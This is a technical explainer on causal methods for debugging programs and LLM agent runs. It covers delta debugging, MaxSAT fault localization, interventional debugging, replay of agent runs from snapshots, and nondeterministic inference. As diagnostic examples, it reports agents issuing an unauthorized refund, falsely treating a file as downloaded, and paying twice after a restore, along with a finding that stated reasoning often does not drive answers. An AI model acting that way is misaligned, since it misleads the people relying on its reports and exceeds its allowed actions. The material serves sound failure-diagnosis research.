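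Delta debugging works entirely by running the program, so it needs no solver or model. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Zeller describes it as a search through subsets of a run's circumstances, which can be parts of the input or the edits made since the last working version. The search ends when every remaining circumstance is relevant to the failure.

Suppose a program crashes on the input `ab<cd&ef`, and that the crash needs both `<` and `&`, although nobody knows this yet. The standard procedure is:

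1. Try each half. Neither `ab<c` nor `d&ef` causes a crash.
2. Try each quarter, and then the input without each quarter. No quarter causes a crash alone, but `<cd&ef` does, so discard `ab`.
3. Continue removing pairs. Removing `<c` or `d&` prevents the crash, but removing `ef` doesn't, which leaves `<cd&`.
4. Repeat with single characters. The program still crashes without `c` and without `d`, which leaves `<&`. Removing either of these prevents the crash.

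This takes 16 tests, compared with 255 for trying every nonempty subset. The result is minimal only in that we can't remove any single piece and still get the failure. A smaller failing input may exist, and when the pieces are code edits, there may be several different sets that can't be reduced further. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of tests, as in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025).

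Delta debugging assumes that tests run quickly and that the same input always gives the same outcome. If the program crashed only half the time, a test could pass by chance, and the procedure would then keep characters that have nothing to do with the crash. A second bug is more dangerous, because if some shorter input crashes for a different reason, the search can end with an explanation of the wrong failure.

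Zeller later applied the same search to the memory of a running program. The result is a cause-effect chain, which *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* (2018) quotes in the form "Initially, variable v1 was x1, thus variable v2 became x2", and so on until the program fails. We can build such a chain for the program that takes three numbers by comparing its failing run on 3, 1, 2 with its passing run on 1, 1, 2.

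Just before line 7, `least` and `most` are both 3 in the failing run, and are 1 and 2 in the passing run. Copying the passing run's `least` into the failing run at this point prevents the failure. Copying `most` doesn't, because line 8 overwrites it. Just before line 9, copying `most` alone prevents the failure. The check therefore failed because `a` was 3, which made `least` 3, which made `most` 1. The variable responsible for the failure changes from `least` to `most` at line 8, which is the faulty line.

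This works out neatly partly because of the variables we chose. Before line 9, copying `least` would also have prevented the failure, and a chain that stayed with `least` would not have drawn attention to line 8. Groce also objects that the user must choose where to pause the runs, that the differences may not be truly minimal, and that mixing two runs may produce a state the program can never reach.

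### The fewest lines to change

We can also look for lines of code that could be changed to make the failing input pass, rather than changing the input or the memory. *Cause Clue Clauses* (Jose and Majumdar, 2010) does this with a MaxSAT solver. Its tool, BugAssist, encodes the failing run as a formula. The solver must satisfy the clauses for the input and the specification, but it may break those for the lines of code. Because the run failed, no solution can satisfy every clause. The solver therefore breaks as few lines as possible, and the broken lines are the suspects. BugAssist records them, forbids that combination and runs the solver again until no suspects remain.

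For the inputs 3, 1, 2, this approach gives four suspects:

- Line 1: if `least` had started at 1, the check would have passed.
- Line 7: if the condition had been false, `most` would have remained 3.
- Line 8: if the line had assigned 3 to `most`, the check would have passed.
- Line 10: if the line had assigned 1 to `least`, the check would have passed.

Three of these lines are correct. A line is a suspect if any replacement for it, even an absurd one, would have made this run succeed. Jose and Majumdar therefore repeat the analysis with other failing inputs and rank lines by how often they are suspects. The inputs 2, 1, 3 rule out line 10, which doesn't run on them, but leave the other three lines tied. A stronger specification with the correct values of `least` and `most` would exclude some absurd replacements.

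For TCAS, Jose and Majumdar had such a specification, because they used the outputs of the correct program. They ran BugAssist 1,440 times on the faulty versions, and the faulty line was among the suspects in 1,367 runs, or 95%. On average, the suspects made up about 8% of the code, which left a programmer roughly 14 lines to check. In some of the misses, the fault was a wrong constant stored in an array, and BugAssist reported the lines that read the array instead of the line that filled it. *Error Invariants* notes that, depending on how the tool encodes the run, it may also miss variables that matter only because they determine which branch executes.

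BugAssist can also try simple repairs, such as raising or lowering a suspect constant by one. In one example, a program adds 2 to an index and reads past the end of an array. Changing the 2 to 3 doesn't help, but changing it to 1 does, so BugAssist suggests that fix.

Each analysis of TCAS took a fraction of a second, but longer runs can take much more time. For a 564-line program, one failing run took 28 seconds to analyze, and another with about seven times as many assignments took 11 hours. The method needs one failing run and no passing run, but it also requires a formula that captures exactly what each line does, and nobody can write such a formula for a call to a language model.

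### Nearby tests that pass

*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2018) looks for small changes to a failing test that make it pass. Its tool, Holmes, generates many variations of the input, runs them, and shows the programmer the passing ones most similar to the original. In one example, a Java library fails to read the hexadecimal number `0Xfade` but reads `0xfade`. Comparing the two executions leads the programmer to a condition that checks for `0x` but not `0X`.

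Unlike delta debugging, this method doesn't require the new input to be smaller, but it does require slight changes to the input to leave the expected result the same. `0Xfade` and `0xfade` meet this requirement because they are the same number. If the tool changed a digit, the expected result would change too, and a test could pass while the program gave the wrong answer.

Johnson and colleagues examined 330 real defects by hand and could reach a verdict on 139. They judged that the method would produce a comparison for 99 of these and that the comparison would help with 76. They state that causal testing applies to 71% of real defects, but that is 99 as a share of the 139, and it falls to 30% as a share of all 330. For 47 of the 76, the search would probably have to run overnight or on rented computers. In a trial with 37 developers, participants identified the cause in 86% of tasks with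 Holmes and 80% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

### Failures that happen only sometimes

All the methods that rerun a program have trouble when the same input sometimes passes and sometimes fails. This is common in programs with several threads, where the outcome can depend on which thread gets to a variable first. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) presents AID, a method for such failures.

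AID first runs the program many times on one input and records conditions such as "this method returned the wrong value" or "these two threads used the same variable at once". It keeps the conditions that occur in every failing run and in no passing run. These all have an Ochiai score of 1, so ranking by score cannot separate them. AID then orders them by time, since a cause must come before its effect, and starts to intervene. It can add a delay, put a lock around a variable, catch an exception, or force a method to return the value it returns in passing runs.

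To save time, AID intervenes on several conditions at once. If the program still fails, none of them is a cause, and AID discards them all. If the failure stops, AID divides the group and tries again. When the failure stops but a later condition still occurs, that condition cannot be causing the failure. An earlier condition that still occurs could be a cause, because the intervention may have blocked its effect.

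Fariha and colleagues tried AID on three open-source applications and three of Microsoft's own:

| Application | Conditions that always accompany failure | Of these, causes | Rounds of intervention | Rounds without time order, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Network control | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build and test | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
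| Health telemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

In total, 292 conditions correlated perfectly with failure, but only 29 of them were causes. This is strong evidence that a high suspiciousness score is not enough to identify a cause. For Npgsql, a library that connects programs to a database, the three causes formed a chain. Two threads raced to use an index, one of them then read past the end of an array, and the resulting exception crashed the application. AID's explanations agreed with the developers' in all six cases.

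The last two columns exaggerate the savings somewhat, because they compare what AID needed with the most that ordinary group testing could need. On artificial programs, which allow a fairer comparison, AID needed 52 rounds in the worst case and group testing needed 217.

AID assumes that each failure has a single root cause and that this cause always leads to the failure by the same route. When two independent faults can each produce the failure, neither has to be present in every failing run, so AID may discard both before it starts. It also uses only interventions without side effects. For example, it can safely force a method that looks up an average salary to return 50, since nothing else changes, but it can't safely force a method that updates a salary to return "OK", because the rest of the program will run as if the salary had changed. Developers have to specify which methods are safe.

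Chance remains a problem even when the interventions are safe. One failure during an intervention shows that the condition was not necessary, but a series of passing runs proves much less. If a program normally fails in one run out of ten, ten reruns will all pass about 35% of the time even when the intervention does nothing.

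## Writing an agent run as a causal model

AID could intervene on methods, locks and exceptions because the program already consisted of such parts. An agent's log is mostly text, so somebody has to decide what counts as a failure, which parts of the run to treat as variables, and how those variables depend on one another. A claim such as "the old page caused the refund" has no definite meaning until they have made those choices.

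### What counts as a failure

The simplest failure condition is a check on the final state. In the wrong-refund example, a script could compare the shop's payments with its current 30-day limit. The result doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote, but the check doesn't cover the steps the agent took. An agent that skips the identity check would pass whenever the customer is who she says she is.

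The expected final state can also be unreasonable. In one run from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated shopping requests, the simulated customer asks for a black lamp without saying which of several she wants, so the agent cannot know which order will pass the check. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) attributes 13 of the 39 τ-bench failures it examines to missing information of this kind.

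A failure condition can instead be a rule about the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example $G(\mathit{tool\_call} \rightarrow X\,\mathit{verify\_output})$, which requires a check immediately after every tool call. *AgentLTL* (2026) tests whether a search came before the final answer, whether the agent opened a file, and whether everything named in the answer appears in some tool result. A program can check all these rules from the trace. But the wrong refund would pass similar rules, because the agent searched before paying and the 60-day limit appears in a tool result.

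The trace may also lack a fact needed to check the rule. For example, whether a customer can still change an order depends on the order's status, which the agent may never have looked up. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) therefore queries the tool's state directly. This assumes that no other process changes that state in the meantime.

For requirements such as empathy, developers have to rely on a language model's judgment, which adds noise. Shah prefers rules for any outcome that people need to trust. Letting a model predict an outcome that nobody has observed is riskier still. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step of a failed run and checks whether the run would then succeed. It executed the altered code for programming tasks, but used a model to predict the result for arithmetic, web search and medical questions. Of the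 555 successful repairs it reports, 354 rely on such predictions.

### AgentRx

Few developers have a full specification for their agent. AgentRx, a diagnostic tool from Microsoft Research, has a language model write one for each failed run:

1. The tool converts the log to a standard format.
2. The model writes constraints for the whole run, using the descriptions of the tools and the policy document if there is one. At each step, it adds constraints based on the task and on what has happened so far.
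3. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies to a given step, and an assertion, which the step satisfies or violates. Some assertions are short programs, and a language model evaluates the others.
4. The tool lists every violation with its evidence. A language model reads this list and the run, then names the critical step and one of nine categories of failure.

In one run, the agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. One constraint's guard selects the step with this claim, and its assertion counts the available options in the shop's data and finds a different number. Another constraint requires the agent to describe a cancellation or exchange and get the customer's explicit consent before carrying it out. If the evidence for a violation is unclear, the step passes.

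The critical step is the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In one run, a browsing agent failed to open a document at step 3, and an earlier dataset had labeled that step as the cause of the failure. But the coordinating agent then handed the job to a file-reading agent, so Barke and colleagues instead mark step 33, where that agent tried to open a file that did not exist.

The first version of their benchmark had 115 failed runs that people had annotated by hand. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that AgentRx found the critical step more often than prompting baselines did, by 23.6 percentage points. The current version has 170 runs. With GPT-5 as the model, the share of critical steps it identified exactly was:

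| Source of the failed runs | Runs | Model reads the log | Model also sees the violations | Best AgentRx variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping requests (τ-bench) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (Flash) | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 36.4% |
| Two earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The violations help most on τ-bench, which has a written policy, and very little on Flash and Magentic-One, which have none. On Flash, the best variant gives the model a checklist of questions about the nine categories instead of the violations.

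*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentRx with three newer models. On the Who&When runs, AgentRx found the right step in 36–40% of cases, compared with 15–18% for a model that simply read the whole log. On a newer collection of runs in which researchers had planted errors, AgentRx scored 64–69% and the model reading the whole log scored 68–72%. The constraints therefore help with only some kinds of failure.

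Like the red dots on a counterexample, AgentRx needs only a trace and some rules. But the exact method behind the dots tests values by flipping them, while AgentRx changes nothing in the run. A violated constraint may have had no effect on the outcome, and whether the agent could still have recovered depends on what would have happened in runs that nobody carried out.

The red dots are also computed from the formula whose failure needs explaining, whereas AgentRx generates its own constraints, and some violations of these are symptoms rather than causes. In one run, the coordinating agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't, and much later a safety filter blocked the run at step 51. Because the evidence pointed to the block, AgentRx diagnosed a triggered guardrail instead of the invented download. In the wrong refund example, a constraint that compares the payment with the limit on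 the retrieved page would not be violated.

### Choosing the variables

Once we have a failure condition, we need variables that could explain it. The same refund run can be described at several levels:

| Variable | A possible intervention | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of one) | Change one word of the agent's reasoning | Thousands of variables, few of which matter alone |
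| Step | Have the agent ask a supervisor instead of paying | May combine a decision with its execution |
| Message | Deliver the current help page | Leaves the agent's own choices unexplained |
| Whole agent | Give the job to a different agent | Doesn't show which action went wrong |
| Scaffold part | Have the payment tool enforce the limit | Requires access to the software, not only the log |

Suppose the log records the agent's decision to refund separately from the payment. Let $D = 1$ if the agent decides to refund and $P = 1$ if the payment goes through, with the equation $P = D$. Suppose we repeat the decision 20 times from the same point and the agent chooses the refund 12 times, and that it always pays once it has decided to refund. Repeating the payment step never prevents the refund, but repeating the decision prevents it 8 times out of 20, so we locate the failure at the decision.

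Now suppose the log has a single step, "decides and pays". Repeating this step prevents the refund 8 times out of 20, so we blame the step that moved the money. Shah calls this answer a category error, but a model with the merged step allows no other. Merging also hides a possible repair, because one variable cannot represent an agent that decides to pay and a tool that stops it. With separate variables, we can change the second equation to $P = D \wedge \mathit{within\ limit}$, which describes a payment tool that rejects late refunds.

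The but-for test does not distinguish $D$ from $P$, because forcing either to 0 prevents the refund. We can distinguish them only by asking which choice could have been different.

Splitting a step is useful only if the text that states the decision affects what the agent does. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) replaced the first reasoning step of an agent built on GPT-4o with a contradictory one and let the agent continue. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is for show. However, the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it, so the later reasoning may well have mattered. The audit also covered only 30 reasoning traces.

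Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, offer some rules for choosing variables, which apply to agents as well:

- Separate variables must not be logically related. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" cannot both be variables, because we cannot set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". "The agent pays" and "the agent pays 180 dollars" have the same problem.
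- The values of one variable must exclude each other. A variable for what the agent relied on, with the values "the page" and "the customer's anger", fails this test because it could have relied on both.
- A variable needs enough values to express every effect that interests us. If a stuck door opens only after a hard push, but any push sets off the alarm, then "pushes hard or not" cannot explain the alarm.

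They also suggest adding variables until the verdict stops changing. But they knew of no general result for predicting when that will happen, so a modeler can only add a few more variables and check whether the verdict changes.

A causal model that leaves out a variable may be unable to represent the true cause of a failure. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studies agents that handle payment problems while messages between financial systems arrive late, twice or never. In one example, an agent closes a case because the message confirming a payment never arrived. If the model's only variables are the agent's steps, the failure can only be attributed to one of those steps, not to the missing message.

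Sharma first tried one variable for each kind of fault, such as "delays" or "duplicates". Combining their separate effects failed to reproduce the actual message schedule in 199 of 240 episodes, because the faults interact. For example, a duplicate's arrival time depends on how late the original was. With a variable for each individual message fault, the model reproduced the schedule in all 240.

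### The model behind Causal Agent Replay

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, writes a run as

$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \ldots, (a_n, o_n), y]$$

The run starts in state $s_0$. The state $s_k$ is everything the agent can see when it chooses action $a_k$: its instructions, the tool descriptions and all messages so far. The language model samples the action from a distribution that depends on this state, written $a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$. The environment then returns the observation $o_k$. At the end, a function supplied by the user gives the whole run an outcome score $y$ between 0 and 1.

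The tool has five interventions. After each one, the agent continues from the altered point, and the tool repeats the continuation to estimate the distribution of outcomes.

| Intervention | Example from the refund run | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resample an action | Let the agent choose again after reading the old page | Was paying a matter of luck? |
| Force an action | Make the agent ask a supervisor | Would asking have prevented the refund? |
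| Replace an observation | Return the current page | Did the old page make the difference? |
| Edit the history | Rewrite the customer's message in a calm tone | Did her anger make the difference? |
| Swap the model | Let another model continue from step 3 | Would that model have avoided the mistake? |

Only forcing an action, replacing an observation or editing the history sets a variable to a chosen value, as an intervention in a structural causal model does. Resampling keeps the state and the model fixed but redraws the random part, which changes what Halpern and Pearl call the context. Swapping the model replaces the equation for every later action. A developer should therefore compare the results carefully. If resampling often prevents the refund, the agent was inconsistent, but we still don't know what inclined it to pay.

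Sharma lists Causal Agent Replay among the methods that intervene only on the agent's steps. This is a fair description of how it assigns blame, which relies on resampling actions. But a user who thought to try it could also supply a missing message by replacing an observation. None of the five operations directly changes the scaffold's control loop or adds a check to a tool. To imitate such a change, the user would have to work out what the altered software would have returned and insert that as an observation.

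### How well the Halpern-Pearl setting fits

The structural models in earlier sections have a fixed, finite list of variables, a finite set of values for each, a known equation for each variable that the model explains, and no cycles. Sharma's payment agents meet all these conditions. The order and the message faults determine when each message arrives, the arrivals determine what each system shows, the agent's program chooses actions from what it has seen, and those actions determine the loss. But these agents are deterministic programs that contain no language model.

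Cycles are the easiest problem to solve when the agent is a language model. The agent may search, read the result and search again, so its searches and observations appear to depend on each other. Giving each step its own variables removes the cycle, because an observation at step 2 can affect the action at step 3 but not the reverse. Once we fix the random draws, the model has exactly one solution.

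Because the variables are dated, "the agent pays at step 3" and "the agent pays at step 5" are different events. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) mentions models with dated variables such as "the bottle shatters at time $t$". If removing the old page would only have delayed the payment from step 3 to step 5, the page caused the payment at step 3 but not the refund. The failure condition should therefore refer to the refund without its timing, unless timing is part of the specification.

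The definition of actual cause doesn't require a written equation for the language model's next action. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) defines generalized models, which only have to specify the possible outcomes for each context and each allowed intervention. The definition of actual cause carries over to these models almost unchanged. A system that restores a run, changes something and continues the run provides these outcomes, but only one sample at a time.

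Listing the allowed interventions also lets us exclude nonsensical ones, such as making a payment tool report success for a call that the agent never made. However, we can no longer use the fast solvers. With ten other variables, we could hold any of 1,024 sets fixed, and testing each with 20 continuations would take 20,480 partial runs of the agent.

**Chance.** One way to handle random choices is to treat the random numbers as part of the context. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for individual tokens:

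$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v \,(\ell_v + U_v)$$

The language model gives each possible token $v$ a score $\ell_v$, and we add a random number $U_v$ drawn from the Gumbel distribution. We then choose the token with the highest total. Once we know the random numbers, the choice is deterministic, so the usual definitions apply.

Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model picks A. An intervention then raises A's probability to 0.7. With the same random numbers, the model must pick A again, although a fresh draw would give B 30% of the time. But other ways of modeling the randomness can give the same probabilities and different answers about what would have happened in this run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel construction always makes the token from the original run more likely in the counterfactual. It therefore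 tends to repeat that run, including its mistakes.

An alternative is to accept that the equations do not settle everything. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defines actual causes for models in which chance remains open, and *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) applies such models to language models. Shah's approach of comparing outcomes over many continuations is simpler, and for deciding what to fix it is usually enough. It tells the shop how often the current page would prevent a refund, though not whether it would have prevented this one. (Whether a replay can reuse the original random numbers is partly a practical question about restoring runs.)

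**Open-ended text.** The definition requires that some other value of the suspected cause would have prevented the failure. When the value can be any text, such a value nearly always exists. At any step before the payment, we could force the agent to write "This order is too old for a refund", and it would probably not pay. Nearly every early step therefore counts as a cause.

We can fix this by limiting the alternatives. We could group texts by what they do, such as paying, refusing or asking a supervisor. We could also resample the model's choice and consider only the actions it produces. Grouping discards detail, since "pays 180 dollars" and "pays 18 dollars" may fall in the same group. Resampling can miss a correct action that the model rarely takes. With either fix, the verdict depends on which alternatives are considered, so the developer should list them with the diagnosis.

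**The number of steps can change.** If the agent reads the current page and refuses, the run may end at step 3, and "what the agent does at step 4" has no value. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) allows an infinite list of variables, most of which can take the value "undefined". Its example is the position of the 77th aircraft on a radar screen that may show fewer than 77. We can still compute the solution step by step as long as each variable depends only on earlier ones.

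This solves the mathematical problem, but steps with the same number may no longer correspond. Step 4 might be a confirmation in one run and a question to a supervisor in another. If we hold step 4 at its actual value while preventing the payment, the agent tells the customer that money is on its way when none is. Naming variables by their role, such as "the first call to the payment tool", is often better, although somebody then has to decide which events play the same role in both runs.

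An agent normally reads everything so far before each action, whereas a gate in a circuit has only a few inputs. Ibeling and Icard's models allow this, so the definition still works. But if each of 50 steps can depend on all earlier ones, the graph has 1,225 arrows and rules out only influence backward in time. We would then have to test many steps that a sparser graph could exclude.

Deng and colleagues try to recover a sparser graph. Their tool, DeFA, links tool requests to results and has a language model identify which earlier content each step used. In one run, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, overlooks an entry at step 16 and reports a wrong count at step 19. The links from 12 to 16 to 19 helped DeFA find the mistake at step 16. On Who&When, DeFA identified the exact step of the mistake in 49–53% of runs, 8–10 percentage points more than the best competing method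 with the same model.

These links are still guesses based on reading the log. Suppose an angry message influences an agent's decision to make a payment, but the agent never mentions the message. A graph built only from uses visible in the log would have no arrow from the message to the payment, so a developer who relied on the graph would never test the message.

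## Restoring an agent run to an earlier state

To find out whether the customer's anger influenced the payment, the shop has to return to the moment before the agent decided, rewrite her message and let the agent continue. If anything else differs from the original run, the test can't separate its effect from the effect of the message. There are four things to restore:

- the environment, such as the order database, the search index and the record of payments
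- the state of running programs, including their memory, open files, network connections and position in any sequence of random numbers
- the history, meaning the instructions, messages and tool results that the model reads before it acts
- the model's sampling, meaning the random numbers that help to pick each token and the arithmetic behind the token scores

The history is usually the easiest part to restore because the log contains it, but restoring it can still fail. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restarted 12 models from 129 points just after an agent had made a mistake. In 49 of 5,748 continuations, the serving software rejected the restored history or the model returned no message. Twelve of these involved a small Llama model whose message format does not allow several tool calls at once, and the agent in the original run had made such calls.

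### Snapshots, re-execution and cached results

The most direct method is to save a snapshot during the run and load it later. Many systems save only the files. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, explain why this is risky. If we roll back the files and leave the programs running, the programs' memory still holds file contents that are no longer on the disk. If we roll back only the programs, they resume with files that have since changed. Dong and colleagues compare several methods:

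| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Includes running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the directory | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | no |
| Save and restart a Docker container | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | no |
| E2B (virtual machine snapshot) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | yes |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. It was designed for searches that backtrack constantly. Someone diagnosing a single failure can tolerate a one-second restore, since running the agent from there will usually take longer.

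Network connections are harder to save because the other end is on another computer. DeltaBox avoids this problem for the connection to the language model by keeping it in a separate program outside the snapshot. Snapshots can also fail without an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, but the program kept using databases it had cached in memory. They noticed only because they compared a fingerprint of the restored data with that of the original.

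Another method is to repeat every recorded action from the beginning without calling the model. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in a simulated retailer's back office. Before changing anything, they check that every observation matches the recorded one byte for byte. Replaying takes longer as runs get longer. Dong and colleagues took 14.2 seconds to restore a coding agent by copying its files and repeating its earlier actions, with about half of that time spent on the actions.

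Re-execution fails when an action gives a different result the second time, for instance because it depends on the clock or the network. Comparing the results, rather than the commands, catches this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticize a study by Min and colleagues, which rebuilt 590 states by re-execution, for checking a fingerprint of the commands, which would have been the same even if the commands had led to a different state. Dokme and colleagues instead checked tool outputs and database values, and dropped 15 candidate starting points that failed the check.

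We can also return the tools' recorded results from a cache instead of running the tools again. This takes few resources and keeps changing sources, such as the web, fixed. But the cache only has results for calls that the original run made. If the agent now reads the current help page and asks a supervisor, the cache has no reply to return. Cached results can also contradict the new run. If we prevent the refund and the agent then checks the order, the cache may still show it as refunded.

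None of these methods can reverse a payment that has already gone out, and a restored agent may send it a second time. Payment services usually recognize a retry by its reference number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that a restored agent writes its request again, often with a new reference number, so the service treats it as a new payment. In their test with a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs paid twice, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

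Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls and returning the recorded response when a restored agent makes an equivalent call, but have not built it yet. For now, a developer should run replays against a simulated payment tool. Shah uses only simulated tools and treats real ones with side effects as out of scope. A diagnosis made with simulated tools depends on how closely they match the real services.

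### Identical snapshots that continued differently

A run restored from an exact copy of everything in the snapshot may still not continue as the original did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment where tools can fail at random. A fixed program that knew the right answers made every call instead of a language model, and tried up to ten times when a tool failed.

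With random failures switched off, snapshots had passed every check. Restored copies were identical in all 108 states tried, and the check detected all 45 small changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp planted to test it. They then chose 24 states from six subject areas and made the tools fail 5% or 20% of the time. Each state had its own seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of random numbers a program will use. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which two continuations differed:

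| What they compared | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and re-executed prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and restored snapshot, same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with one another, same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Original run and snapshot with the saved random position | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

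The five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they often differed from the run they were supposed to reproduce. Each copy restarted the random sequence from the beginning, while the original run continued from where it was at the snapshot. For example, if the sequence begins 0.61, 0.34, 0.03 and a tool call fails when its number is below 0.05, an original run that made two calls before the snapshot would use 0.03 for its next call and fail. Every restored copy would use 0.61 for that call and succeed.

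The snapshot had left out the position in the random number sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, the differences disappeared. Using the same seed without the position had hardly helped. The measured differences were in 38% and 83% of states, compared with about 45% and 84% expected from two unrelated random sequences.

A developer who compared only final grades would have noticed nothing, because the program retried after each failure until it succeeded. A language model might give up after a failed call or try a different tool. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this, so we don't know how often such a difference would change a diagnosis. They also wrote their own snapshot software, which saved the benchmark's data but not the program's memory. A snapshot of the whole process should normally include the random number generator's position, which is kept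 in memory.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in a run's history should report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which unedited restored runs agree with a reference run. The reference has to be the live run or one rebuilt by re-execution, since copies of one snapshot can agree with each other and all be wrong. Researchers should set the required rate in advance and count the restorations that failed.

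How a restored run must match a live one depends on the claim. Every step must match, given the same random numbers, if we want to say what would have happened in one particular run. To say how often a change would help, we only need restored and live runs to have similar distributions of outcomes, within a margin set beforehand, and checking this requires repeated runs of both kinds.

None of the replay methods they reviewed, including those of Shah and Bonagiri and colleagues, comes with such a certificate. A certificate also has limits. If the 24 states had been a random sample, agreement in all of them would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. A continuation that calls other tools may also depend on parts of the state that the test never used.

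### Why hosted models vary at temperature 0

An exact match is hardest to get when the model runs on another company's servers. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same output.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

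The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can matter:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\quad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Heavier traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens have almost the same score, the model may then pick a different one, and everything after it can change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also matter, and that the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering.

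Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, now offers a deterministic mode based on this work (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *LLM-42* (2026) argues for applying determinism only to requests that need it, such as safety audits, so that other users' requests aren't slowed.

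Exact replay is realistic for developers who serve the model themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced all 34 calls on a server they controlled. Through a hosted service, at temperature 1 and with the same seed, they reproduced none of four calls, though they could not rule out that the service ignored the seed.

### A fresh draw or the same luck

When exact replay is impossible, developers let the agent continue several times and compare the outcomes. Suppose the support agent paid in the run we are diagnosing. Suppose also that it pays in 60% of continuations with the outdated page and in 30% with the current one, and asks a supervisor in the rest.

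If we insert the current page and draw new random numbers, the agent will pay 30% of the time. We could also ask whether it would have paid with the current page and the same random numbers as in the original run. Suppose we rank all possible draws from most to least favorable to paying, so that the agent pays on the top 60% of draws with the old page and on the top 30% with the current page. Since the agent paid with the old page, its draw was in the top 60%, so the chance that it would still have paid with the current page is one half.

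The Halpern-Pearl definition holds the context fixed, including the random numbers, so it applies to a replay with the same random draws. Most agent replays, including those of Shah and of Canale and Soulis, use fresh draws. These are suitable for choosing a repair because future customers' runs will not repeat this customer's draws.

Fresh draws can also make an irrelevant step look important. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a run of four steps to show this. The first and third do nothing. The second is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the values from the retrieval and the tool call. In the actual run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. Mahale redraws each step in turn and compares the average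 result with that outcome:

| Step redrawn | Change with fresh draws afterward | Change with the same luck afterward |
|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When we redraw the first idle step and continue with fresh draws, we also redraw the retrieval, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. This makes the idle step look just as important as the retrieval, partly because we are comparing the average with a single actual outcome. If we instead compare it with placebo reruns, which repeat the original action and then continue with fresh draws, the effect is 0 for the idle step and −0.45 for the retrieval.

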